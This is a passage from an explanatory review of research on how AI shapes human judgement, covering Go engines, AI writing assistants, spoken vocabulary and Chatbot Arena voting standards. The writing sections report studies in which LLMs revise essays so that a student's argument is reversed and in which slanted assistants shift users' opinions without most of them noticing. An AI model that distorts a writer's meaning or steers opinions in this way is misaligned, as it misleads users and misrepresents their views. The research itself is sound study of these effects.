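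AlphaGo can't have caused the fall in variety before 2016. Beheim links that fall to many small communities of players merging into a few large ones, and *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) warns against blaming AI for changes that may come from the networks through which people share information. Online chess provides more direct evidence that AI can narrow variety. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that groups of players with more AI feedback played a narrower range of openings (a correlation of −0.59), and used changes to the feedback feature to test whether the feedback was the cause. Some of the lost openings may have been bad, but a community that plays fewer openings also has fewer alternatives if its favourites turn out to be flawed.

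### Which machine habits people keep

A better strategy can also be lost as people pass it on. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, had 177 people solve puzzles in chains of eight. Each puzzle was a network of six points joined by arrows, and players won or lost a set number of points for following each arrow. They watched the previous player's route and saw its score, then had 15 seconds to enter their own eight-move route.

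People tend to reject routes that pass through a large loss, even when bigger gains follow. They might choose four moves worth 20 points each (80 in total) over losing 100 and then winning 140 three times (320 in total). In half of the chains, the researchers put an algorithm in the second position, which they had tuned to perform about as well as a person overall but to be much more willing to accept large losses.

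On puzzles where avoiding losses was a mistake, the player directly after the algorithm gained about 31 points from it. The next player gained about 13, which could have been chance, and later players gained nothing detectable. Participants didn't know which routes came from an algorithm, so distrust of machines can't explain the decline. When routes had equal scores, they still copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from people. Players in all-human chains also copied less from routes with large losses. The strategy faded because it went against a preference that each new player brought to the puzzle. Chains of learners in language research drift back to their initial leaning in a similar way.

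A follow-up by Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, found a strategy that lasted much better. They created 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players, and put three machines in the first generation of half the groups.

| | Chains of eight (2022) | Groups of eight (follow-up) |
|---|---|---|
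| Whom players learned from | The previous player | Someone they chose after seeing five players' average scores |
| What they could learn | A route through one puzzle | A rule that worked on new puzzles: accept early losses to reach the largest rewards |
| Advantage of the machine's strategy | Moderate, and only on some puzzles | Up to 2,650 points, against 2,000 for avoiding losses |
| How long it lasted | One or two players | Through all four later generations in 9 of 15 groups |

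In the follow-up, only one of 600 people in the human-only groups discovered the rule. In the groups with machines, 30% to 50% of people in each generation could describe it in writing, so many understood it and were not just copying moves. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that people keep a machine's strategy when it is hard for them to discover, easy to learn and recognisably better. The two experiments differed in several ways, so they don't show how much each condition matters.

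The 3-3 invasion fits these conditions well. Professionals had dismissed it, the new sequence was short enough to learn, and engines showed its value as a chance of winning. An engine's judgement of a complicated middle-game fight is much harder to learn, which may be why agreement rose less there. Professionals also return to their engines every day, but players later in the chains never saw the algorithm. A simulation in the 2022 paper suggested that repeated contact could sustain an improvement, so professionals might lose some of their gains if they stopped using engines.

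A strategy can seem better when it isn't, though. Every player in the follow-up got a score, but a doctor deciding whether to copy an AI's list of warning signs doesn't get one.

### Why Go differs from most advice

Go has an outside check because every game has a winner, however the players or engines evaluated the moves. Game results are better for testing engines than individual moves. If a new opening raised a player's chance of winning from 50% to 52%, the player would need about (2 × 0.5 / 0.02)² = 2,500 games before the gain was two standard errors above zero. In practice, players trust an engine's evaluation of a move because the engine wins so reliably. Beheim cites a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, while no human has exceeded 3,900. On that scale, a human rated 3,900 would expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it.

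Engines can still have blind spots. Researchers built a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo and found that it misjudged positions in which an opponent slowly encircled its stones. In 2023, the amateur Kellin Pelrine repeatedly beat the engine this way. The losses left no doubt that its assessment had been wrong. If an AI's advice to patients had a similar weakness, experts might disagree for years about whether the advice was a mistake.

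Players have learned from the machines, as people in London did from the accurate dots algorithm, but their new habits have little influence on the next machine. The original AlphaGo learned partly from human games, but AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and learned by playing against itself, with wins and losses as its only feedback. KataGo also learns mainly through self-play. If professionals everywhere adopted a bad move, engines trained this way wouldn't come to prefer it.

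This independence makes agreement between people and engines more informative. AlphaGo Zero was trained without human games, yet Beheim points out that it arrived at many of the openings people had developed over centuries, which is good evidence that those openings are sound. A language model's agreement with experts is weaker evidence, because the model may only be repeating their writing.

Game results provide an outside check on judgement in Go, but only on judgement about how to win. Beheim notes that engines take no account of elegance or excitement, which many players and spectators also value. If years of study with engines have changed what professionals find beautiful, the results of their games can't show whether their taste has improved.

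## Writing with AI: what comes to sound right and look finished

An essay has no final score, so writers mostly judge it by rereading it. When an AI has drafted or revised the essay, they also have to decide whether the wording expresses what they meant. Researchers have found evidence that AI assistance can change the text writers approve, the opinions they hold afterwards, and the language they use without AI. The best evidence for the third change concerns vocabulary, where changes usually do little harm.

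### What happens to the text

For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chatbot to use however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 used it lightly, for example to look something up, or not at all. The other 27 let it write a large part of the essay.

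The share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 40 of every 100 unassisted essays had been neutral, about 68 of every 100 from heavy users would have been.

The researchers randomised access to the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness has more reason to let the chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would have avoided this problem. The researchers also used another LLM to classify which essays were neutral. The figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that AI moved people away from a position they held.

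Heavy users noticed some of what they had lost. They rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied. These ratings concern style, so they don't show whether the writers noticed when an essay no longer took a side.

A second part of the research avoids self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, along with an expert's feedback on each and the student's revision. They gave three LLMs the same drafts and feedback. The students' revisions changed the meaning slightly and in various directions, while the LLMs' revisions changed it more and mostly in the same direction, even when the LLMs were asked only to correct grammar. One student had argued that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America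 was perhaps not ready for them. The corrected version said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason, and it dropped the "perhaps".

In these essays the LLMs tended to move the argument towards support for self-driving cars, so AI revision doesn't always make writing more neutral. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found that AI help can make writers' opinions seem more extreme. In their main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph about each. An AI wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's own paragraph, and the writers edited it until it reflected their opinion. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated the writers of the AI versions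 as more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8 points).

The two results are compatible if the direction depends on the request. Röttger and colleagues gave the AI a stance to argue for, but someone who only types in a question about money and happiness does not.

The AI paragraphs also seemed more finished. Readers rated them 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer. The writers edited only 23% of them, and 63% of the time preferred the AI's paragraph to the one they had already written. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better. They may sometimes have been right, since people can recognise a good statement of their view that they couldn't have written themselves. But when the researchers asked about possible side effects, most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme. Apparently they would accept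 a clear, well-informed paragraph even if it overstated their position.

Warnings made no reliable difference. In a follow-up with 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a pop-up warning before they edited and again before they chose. One example was that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warned writers edited and preferred the AI paragraphs about as often as the others. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference. However, a writer can know about the general tendency and still miss it in a particular paragraph.

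The researchers had more success when they trained a program on the readers' ratings and used it to steer the AI towards less distorted paragraphs. But writers then accepted the AI's text less often, so a developer who judged a writing assistant only by its acceptance rate would have a reason to leave the distortion in.

Professional judgements can change in the same way. Abdulhai and colleagues examined peer reviews for a leading AI conference, where a detection program had classed 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. For each of about 9,000 papers, they compared one human review with one AI review. The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while the AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work.

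This could affect the standard, because researchers revise their papers to satisfy whatever reviews they receive. It doesn't show, though, that reviewers now care less about clarity when they write their own reviews.

### What the writer thinks afterwards

Writers can approve a slanted text without coming to believe it. To distinguish approval from belief, researchers have to ask writers for their opinion after they stop using the assistant.

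In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an older LLM, in grey text whenever they paused. For 508 of them, the researchers had instructed GPT-3 to argue that social media is good, and for the other 491, that it is bad.

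People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the positive assistant and by 0.19 in the other direction with the negative one, which is both carry-over and uptake. The posts shifted much further, by about 0.5 standard deviations.

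Only 10% of writers who agreed with the assistant's slant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

A newer study by Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues (2026) extended this to the death penalty, voting rights for felons and other contested issues. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, over 2,500 people took part in two experiments, and those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a scale from 1 to 5. Around three quarters of the participants who had AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

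People who accepted none of the suggested words, about 30% of participants by Dolan's account, shifted too. This group was self-selected, but that probably made a shift towards the AI's position harder to detect. In the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accept none should start out further from its position than average.

Dolan also reports that live suggestions changed opinions more than a plain list of the same arguments, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole effect. The timing of the suggestions may matter. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers often began to judge a suggestion before they had finished their own thought, then developed the suggested idea. Topics in the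 suggestions were more likely to turn up in the essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the result.

Mor Naaman, who worked on all three of these studies, asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, according to Science News. This should keep AI from influencing his first idea, but it may still influence the final text. Participants in the study by Röttger and colleagues had also written their own paragraphs first, and most still chose the AI's.

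Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Naaman saying that the team warned people about the bias before and after they wrote, and that "nothing helped". Warnings had worked somewhat better in the simulated diagnosis task, where participants could check the AI's labels. Arguments about the death penalty are harder to check. When the assistant suggests that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment, it is offering a real argument that many people make. The bias lies in which arguments the assistant offers and which it leaves out.

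These experiments show that a slanted assistant can change opinions, but the effects are probably larger than an ordinary assistant would have in a single session, because the researchers deliberately chose strong slants. Bhat and colleagues point to evidence that supposedly neutral models also have political and moral biases. *IssueBench* (2025) provides about 2.5 million realistic writing requests for measuring such biases issue by issue. An ordinary assistant's bias may be weaker than those in the experiments, but people encounter it far more often.

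Jakesch and colleagues also measured opinions within minutes of the writing task, so their results don't show how long the shift lasts. One small study suggests that some effects of writing with AI outlast the session. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students did creative tasks over several days, and the ideas of those who had used ChatGPT remained more alike after the researchers took it away. The study doesn't show whether the students' opinions changed.

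### Words that spread in speech

If "delve" appears more often in articles, the most likely reason is that ChatGPT wrote some of the sentences. Unscripted speech is better evidence that people have picked up ChatGPT's vocabulary, because speakers have to choose the words themselves. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues searched podcasts for words ChatGPT uses unusually often, and they have since extended the data to April 2026.

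The researchers identified the words GPT models favor by asking the models to polish human-written texts, most of which predated ChatGPT, and counting which words became more common. "Delve" came at or near the top. They then collected podcast conversations in which at least two speakers took turns. To remove scripted episodes, they used a program trained on people's ratings of how spontaneous speech sounded. This left 824,634 episodes totaling 737,083 hours.

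To estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed, the researchers used a *synthetic control*. They made a weighted blend of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, choosing the weights so that the blend's frequency over time matched that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The blend's frequency after the release is the estimate. If it predicts that 100 episodes in some period would contain "delve" and 144 do, the word is 44% above its expected level.

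| Podcasts | "Delve" 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | "Delve" in the last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The first figure is the most reliable, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. The rise in education podcasts could more easily be due to chance, and sports podcasts showed a slight fall.

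Words other than "delve" were also affected. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common than expected in science and technology podcasts and 8 became less common. Chance was an unlikely explanation for 13 of the increases and 2 of the decreases.

Some of the speakers may have been reading from scripts. The filter identified spontaneous speech with about 90% accuracy, so some scripted material probably remained, but to explain the result it would have to account for much of the rise in the podcasts that passed the filter. Ordinary fashion is harder to rule out, because some of these words were already becoming more common before 2022. The synthetic control allows for such trends if they continue as before. Yakura and colleagues also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released on each of 28 earlier dates, and found no similar acceleration. A fashion could still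 have taken off by coincidence in late 2022, but it would have had to involve the particular words that ChatGPT overuses.

A smaller study gives more mixed results. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words from science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common, five of them by a statistically significant amount, while "crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common. Combined use of the 20 words rose by roughly 23%, compared with about 3% for a set of synonyms. Use of "delve" rose by 47%, close to the other study's estimate, but the word was too rare in this collection to rule out chance. One of the five significant increases was in "align", perhaps because people were talking more about aligning AI with human values.

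Anderson and colleagues had no estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT, and they leave open whether AI caused the change. They suggest that LLMs may have accelerated a fashion that had already begun.

Yakura and colleagues therefore added an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

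Random assignment makes the cause clear, though the test came only minutes after the game. People also pick up words from one another, and the researchers describe the effect as similar in size to that in human conversation. Unlike a human partner, however, the same chatbot may be talking with millions of people.

Use of "delve" later fell, which shows that uptake can reverse. The fall began around the time people started to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, and many may have avoided it for that reason. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed above their expected levels.

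### When a change of wording matters

Someone who says "mug" instead of "cup" still describes the same object, and "delve" seldom tells a listener anything that "explore" wouldn't. These changes are mostly harmless, and useful to researchers because they are easy to count. The corrected essay about self-driving cars is different, because the corrections would change what a reader thought the student believed.

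Röttger and colleagues found that readers took AI-assisted writers to be better educated and better paid, and trusted writers more when the AI had distorted their text more. If readers get used to the polish of AI-assisted writing, a plain paragraph may start to look unfinished even when its argument is just as good, as in the example of AI-drafted replies to patients. But words that readers recognise as AI's can damage a writer's credibility.

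The podcast studies found that vocabulary spread among people talking freely, while the co-writing experiments found that opinions shifted after a short session with a deliberately biased assistant. It is plausible that ordinary assistants gradually change which positions seem reasonable, but the increased use of words like "meticulous" isn't evidence that they do.

Some reporting goes beyond the evidence. In August, Tangermann (2026) described research on customer-service chatbots in *Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic*. The University of Birmingham had already announced the research as a finding in *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots*. Both are based on a paper in *AI & Society* by Inci Toral-Manson, Selcen Ozturkcan and colleagues, which proposes the term "robotoid humanness" for customers who adapt to a machine's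 pace and logic. The paper offers a hypothesis about how customers might change and does not measure how they speak. Tangermann notes further down that nobody has yet tested the framework in the real world.

### From published text to the next model

Developers train LLMs on published text, so changes in how people write could reach later models. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) measured changes in news writing, the first part of this process. For each language, it compared how often 20 AI-associated words and a matched set of ordinary words appeared in 2020–2021 and in 2023–2024. The AI-associated words became 15.1% more common on average, while the matched words became 4.5% less common. The AI-associated words became more common in 26 languages, with the largest increase in Romanian (88.9%), and less common in the other eight.

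These figures mix articles that an AI wrote, AI drafts that a journalist edited, and sentences that a journalist wrote alone after reading a lot of AI text. Only the last kind involves carry-over. A developer who filtered every machine-written article out of training data would still leave those sentences in.

The rest of the loop, in which text written with AI shapes later models, is mostly assumed. Bhat and colleagues think future models will likely learn from such text, which could entrench the AI's biases. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training, and *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, raises the possibility that training data will become less diverse. One test, which none of these works includes, would be to train one model on text from people who regularly use AI and another on similar text from people who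 don't, and see whether the first shows more of the original AI's habits.

The history of "delve" suggests that published text alone doesn't determine what later models write. The word had spread through scientific writing by 2024, yet GPT-5 has a much weaker preference for it than earlier GPT models had. Yakura and colleagues attribute the change to OpenAI's response to public attention. Developers are less likely to correct a habit that nobody has noticed, such as leaving out one kind of argument.

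Anderson and colleagues cite research suggesting that LLMs came to overuse such words when developers trained them on people's ratings of their answers. If that is right, published text may not have been the main source of the habit, and ratings may affect the next model's writing more than published text does.

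## Chatbot Arena: voters who became harder to satisfy

Ratings also carry human judgement back to developers, who can use them to compare models over time only if raters keep roughly the same standard. Researchers can check whether they do in the records of Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbots wrote them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a collaboration between several universities launched the site in 2023, and that it had collected over 3 million votes by the time of the paper. The site is now called Arena.

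A visitor types any question or request, sees two answers side by side, and clicks one of four buttons to say that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, it's a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because it is hard to get many different people to grade answers by the same rules.

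The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. If two chatbots have ratings $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, the first beats the second with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\xi_2-\xi_1}}.$$

The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 10 to every rating would leave every prediction the same, so the leaderboard can show that one chatbot is better than another, but not that either is good. Only the fourth button records a judgement about whether the responses are good enough. LMArena, as the site called itself for a time, describes that judgement as finding that both responses "aren't up to your standards".

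Arena's *FAQ* says that companies test unreleased models on the site under codenames, that votes can influence which of these models go forward, and that the site shares conversations with companies working on their models.

### The same models, month after month

Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Sometimes it has, because a company can change the model behind a product name. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) investigated whether the users had changed instead. It used only votes on models that had stayed the same. These were either dated versions that companies publish as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, or open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Of about 1.8 million votes between May 2023 and August 2024, 1,260,967 compared two unchanged models.

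A further analysis compared each pair of models only with itself at other times, so that the arrival of better or worse models couldn't affect the result. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024. For those pairs combined, it went from 15.5% to 23.3% over an average of about five months.

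The direction of the change is clearer than its speed. Half of the votes were on pairs that stayed on the site for about two months or less, so Chen and colleagues had to estimate the trend from many short, overlapping records. A rise of 1.71 points a month would total about 26 points over 15 months, but their month-by-month estimates show a total rise of 17.8 points, or about 1.2 a month. Among the few pairs with at least six months of votes, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

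Across all votes on the site, including those on new models, the share of "both are bad" barely moved, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Yet a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, an improvement that the share of "both are bad" votes doesn't reflect.

### A higher bar and a steady ranking

The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, while ties stayed level. Among the votes that picked a winner, the stronger model won about two thirds. This share had no trend in 2024. Over seven months it changed by between −1.9 and +1.9 points, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. The share was less steady in 2023, when it fell by as much as 9.4 points during months with few votes and few models.

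Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of a vote. Let $q_a$ and $q_b$ be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and let $r$ be the voter's acceptance threshold. The voter rejects both answers when

$$\max(q_a,q_b)<r$$

and otherwise picks the better one. The table shows 100 invented comparisons between a stronger model, A, and a weaker one, B, leaving out ties.

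| Quality of the better answer | A's answer is better | B's answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| Above 60 | 50 | 25 |
| 50 to 60 | 6 | 3 |
| Below 50 | 10 | 6 |

With a threshold of 50, voters reject both answers 16 times, and A wins 56 of the other 84 comparisons. With a threshold of 60, they reject both answers 25 times, and A wins 50 of the other 75. A's share is two thirds in both cases.

A's share stays the same only because A also wins two thirds of the comparisons in the middle row. If A had won all nine, its share would have fallen from 70% to 67% as the threshold rose, even though voters could tell good answers from bad ones just as well as before. So the model doesn't guarantee a steady ranking. Chen and colleagues expected a steady ranking because a moving reference point, or adaptation level, should affect side-by-side choices much less than a verdict such as "both are bad".

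A moving threshold can still affect ratings slightly. Chen and colleagues calculated ratings by counting a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. In the example, this lowers A's score from 64% to 62.5% and shrinks its lead from 100 to 89 points on the Elo scale used in chess. A stays ahead, but B seems to be catching up even though neither model has changed.

### Higher standards or sharper eyes

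Suppose the threshold stays at 50, but voters start reading more carefully and notice enough flaws to lower the perceived quality of every answer by 10. They will now reject both answers when

$$\max(q_a-10,\;q_b-10)<50, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad \max(q_a,q_b)<60.$$

A threshold of 60 would produce exactly these votes, so the Arena data can't distinguish a higher threshold from closer scrutiny. Chen and colleagues use "pickier" for both. The difference matters a good deal for the feedback loop, because learning to spot invented references makes a voter a better judge and starting to reject correct answers for being plain does not.

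An earlier test gives some reason to doubt that voters were checking facts more carefully. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge a sample of Arena comparisons, using a search engine to check the answers. The students preferred GPT-4-Turbo to two weaker models between 82.5% and 89.4% of the time, while ordinary voters had preferred it 76.3% and 81.2% of the time. Since careful checking favoured the stronger model, its share of wins should have risen if ordinary voters had begun to check this carefully in 2024, and it didn't. Voters may still have become more alert to flaws that strong and weak models share, such as padding.

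Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to settle the question. Researchers could ask people to find the errors in an answer and, separately, to say whether it was acceptable. If people found no more errors than before but rejected more answers, their threshold for an acceptable answer must have risen.

### Testing other explanations

The estimated rise might reflect changes in the questions, the models or the website rather than in the voters. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in 28 ways and estimated a rise every time. The table gives some of these results, along with others from analyses that follow individual voters.

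| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad" per month |
|---|---|
| All pairs of unchanged models | 1.71 points |
| The same, adjusted for the prompts' language, content and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English requests without follow-up questions | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Votes between one change to the web page and the next | 1.03 |
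| The same voter over time | 1.90 |
| The same voter on the same pair of models | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

*Prompts.* People may ask harder questions as they learn what chatbots can do. Adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the result, but the adjustment relied on labels assigned by an LLM, because the public records don't include the prompts' text. Comparing votes on identical questions would be more convincing, and the nearest substitute was a set of prompts that recurred often. The rise among these was 1.61 points a month, but there were so few votes that chance could explain it. Chen and colleagues also calculated that, to explain the entire rise, unrecorded differences between prompts would have to affect the result 36 times as strongly as the recorded differences under a standard assumption, but only 2.7 times as strongly under a less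 favourable one. Harder questions could account for part of the rise, though probably not all of it.

A company can give an unchanged model new hidden instructions or a tighter length limit. Such changes would often affect how much the model writes, so the researchers looked separately at eight models whose answers had stayed about the same length. The rise was smaller for these models but still clear.

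Programmers changed the voting page's code 56 times during the period. After the 11 largest changes, the share of "both are bad" votes moved up or down by an average of 1.6 points, the same as at dates picked for comparison. But in the last week of the data, traffic surged and the share rose sharply. Without that week, the overall rise was 1.56 points a month.

Votes may have become harsher because early visitors were enthusiasts and later ones were more sceptical. This can't be the whole explanation if individual voters also became harsher, as the 24,508 whose records covered at least a month apparently did. But the records identify voters by network address, which people in an office can share and an internet provider can reassign from one household to another. Newcomers were harsher the later they arrived, so an address that passed from an early visitor to a later one would look like a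 single voter who had become harder to please. Address changes would have to be common to produce the whole effect, but they make this evidence weaker than it would be with registered users.

An answer may look poor to someone who has just read an excellent one. The site chooses which models a voter sees, so Chen and colleagues could test this by looking at each voter's previous comparison. Voters who had just seen a stronger model were no more likely to vote "both are bad" on the next pair. For every 100 extra rating points in the previous comparison, the chance of that vote fell by 0.11 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09.

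This result rules out a large immediate effect, but it is weak evidence about slow adaptation. Over the whole period, "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs rose by about 7.3 points for every 100-point rise in the average rating of the site's models. If a voter's reference point were the average of the last 200 comparisons, a single comparison would account for only 7.3 / 200, or about 0.04 points, which is too small for the test to have detected.

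### What changed the voters?

Chen and colleagues think that people came to expect more because they had used better AI. This is plausible, especially since newcomers were already harsher on their first recorded vote, presumably after using chatbots elsewhere. But nobody measured which systems the voters had used. The average quality of the models on Arena rose in almost a straight line (its correlation with time was 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well. For example, the novelty of chatbots may have worn off, or people may have read more about their mistakes.

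*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) suggests another mechanism. In its experiments, people sorted items into categories, one of which gradually became rare. When nobody told them whether they were right, they widened the rare category to include milder cases. Arena voters get no feedback either, and very bad answers probably became rarer as models improved, so voters may have begun to call mediocre answers bad.

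When people did get feedback on each case, their threshold still tended to shift, but in the opposite direction, and they became more reluctant to use the rare category. A radiologist who learns the outcome of every scan could therefore start to miss rare cancers.

The findings may not apply to most people who use chatbots today. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, who try many models and may adjust their expectations faster than other people. The data also end in August 2024. Models have improved a lot since then, but people's standards could have risen with them, levelled off or begun to differ more from person to person.

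### Unchanged models as a measuring stick

Chen and colleagues also showed how to correct for the drift. Suppose people reject both answers in 15% of a model's comparisons in January and 24% in June, while the share for pairs of other unchanged models rises from 17% to 25%. Eight of the nine points then reflect a general change in voting, and only one needs an explanation specific to the model.

They tested this *re-anchoring* on 18 unchanged models that had at least 10,000 votes each over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that drift from the model's own results. Before the correction, "both are bad" votes were rising by an average of 1.40 points a month, and 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a clear rise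 and one had a clear fall.

This result is further evidence that companies did not quietly degrade their models, since many companies would have had to do so at about the same pace. It is weaker evidence against the idea that prompts became harder, because harder prompts would also affect all the models. Saved questions with saved answers would be a better reference, because neither could change.

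Re-anchoring can show how far a standard has moved, but not whether the old standard or the new one was better, because the same voters judge the reference models and there is no outside check. Some drift may be worth keeping. If people now need more from a chatbot than in 2023, a company should want to know that its old model no longer satisfies them. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the raw and corrected figures.

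The same problem can affect the labels that developers use in training. These are usually comparisons between two answers, but can also include ratings on a scale (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The usual method for learning from comparisons, like Arena's ratings, depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores (*Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data*, 2026). If people become equally strict about every answer, their comparisons will stay the same.

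Labels such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable" don't have this protection. Suppose an answer of quality 55 was labelled "acceptable" in 2023, when the threshold was 50, and an answer of quality 58 was labelled "unacceptable" in 2024, when the threshold had risen to 60. A developer who pools the labels from both years will teach the next model to prefer the worse answer. Developers could detect the problem by recording the date of each label and having people re-rate some saved answers every few months.

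Rising standards leave comparisons between answers unaffected only if they rise evenly. If years of reading long answers made people care more about length, their choices between long and short answers would also change. This could have happened even though Arena's overall ranking stayed steady, because Chen and colleagues combined the results of many pairs, and changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

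### Do people think their preferences have changed?

In another study, people who used AI far more than before said they still wanted the same things from it. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 530 people who in 2023 had described in their own words how an AI should behave. By 2025, the proportion who used chatbots daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. When shown their 2023 descriptions, 92% agreed or strongly agreed that these still represented their preferences.

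This doesn't contradict the Arena result, because Kirk and colleagues measured which qualities people said they wanted, while the "both are bad" button measures whether an answer has enough of them. Someone who asked for accurate and polite answers in 2023 may want the same in 2025, but reject an answer that would once have seemed accurate enough.

The 92% may also overstate how stable the preferences were. When the researchers invited participants to edit their statements to reflect their current views, 46.8% did. Most edits were small, and some only corrected the wording, but the share of participants who asked for personalised guidance rose from 42.2% to 49.8%. People also find it easier to agree with a reasonable statement than to write a new one, particularly when a researcher has just told them it is theirs.

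People can fail to object when told they preferred an answer they had actually rejected. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people each chose the better of two AI answers 20 times. On four of those trials, the next page presented the rejected answer as their choice and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. In 91% of the 200 swaps, participants didn't report anything wrong. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. One participant chose an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, then praised the rejected answer for its "specific and accurate information", although it contained factual errors.

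If people will defend an answer they rejected seconds earlier, some of the 92% may have endorsed their old statements mainly because the researchers told them the statements were theirs. But Wu's headline figure makes the effect look stronger than it was. Only 21% of the explanations drew on the swapped answer, while 34.5% still matched the answer the person had chosen, and most of the rest were too vague to classify. Some participants may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet, since 40% showed some awareness of them during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. The explanation page also showed only one answer, so participants couldn't look back at the other.

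People probably know their own principles better than they know two unfamiliar pieces of AI text. Wu cites earlier experiments in which participants caught between a third and a half of the changes researchers had made to their moral and political answers. Choice blindness is therefore a reason to treat the 92% with caution, but it doesn't show that the endorsements were meaningless. Researchers could measure the effect by reversing one principle in some participants' old statements. If nearly as many people endorsed the altered versions, the original figure would mean little.

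Even a reliable version of that question wouldn't show whether people had become harder to satisfy. The 2023 study makes a direct test possible, because participants also rated individual AI answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Researchers could show the same people the same answers again, with the old ratings hidden, and see whether the scores fall.

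## Chatbots trained on users' approval

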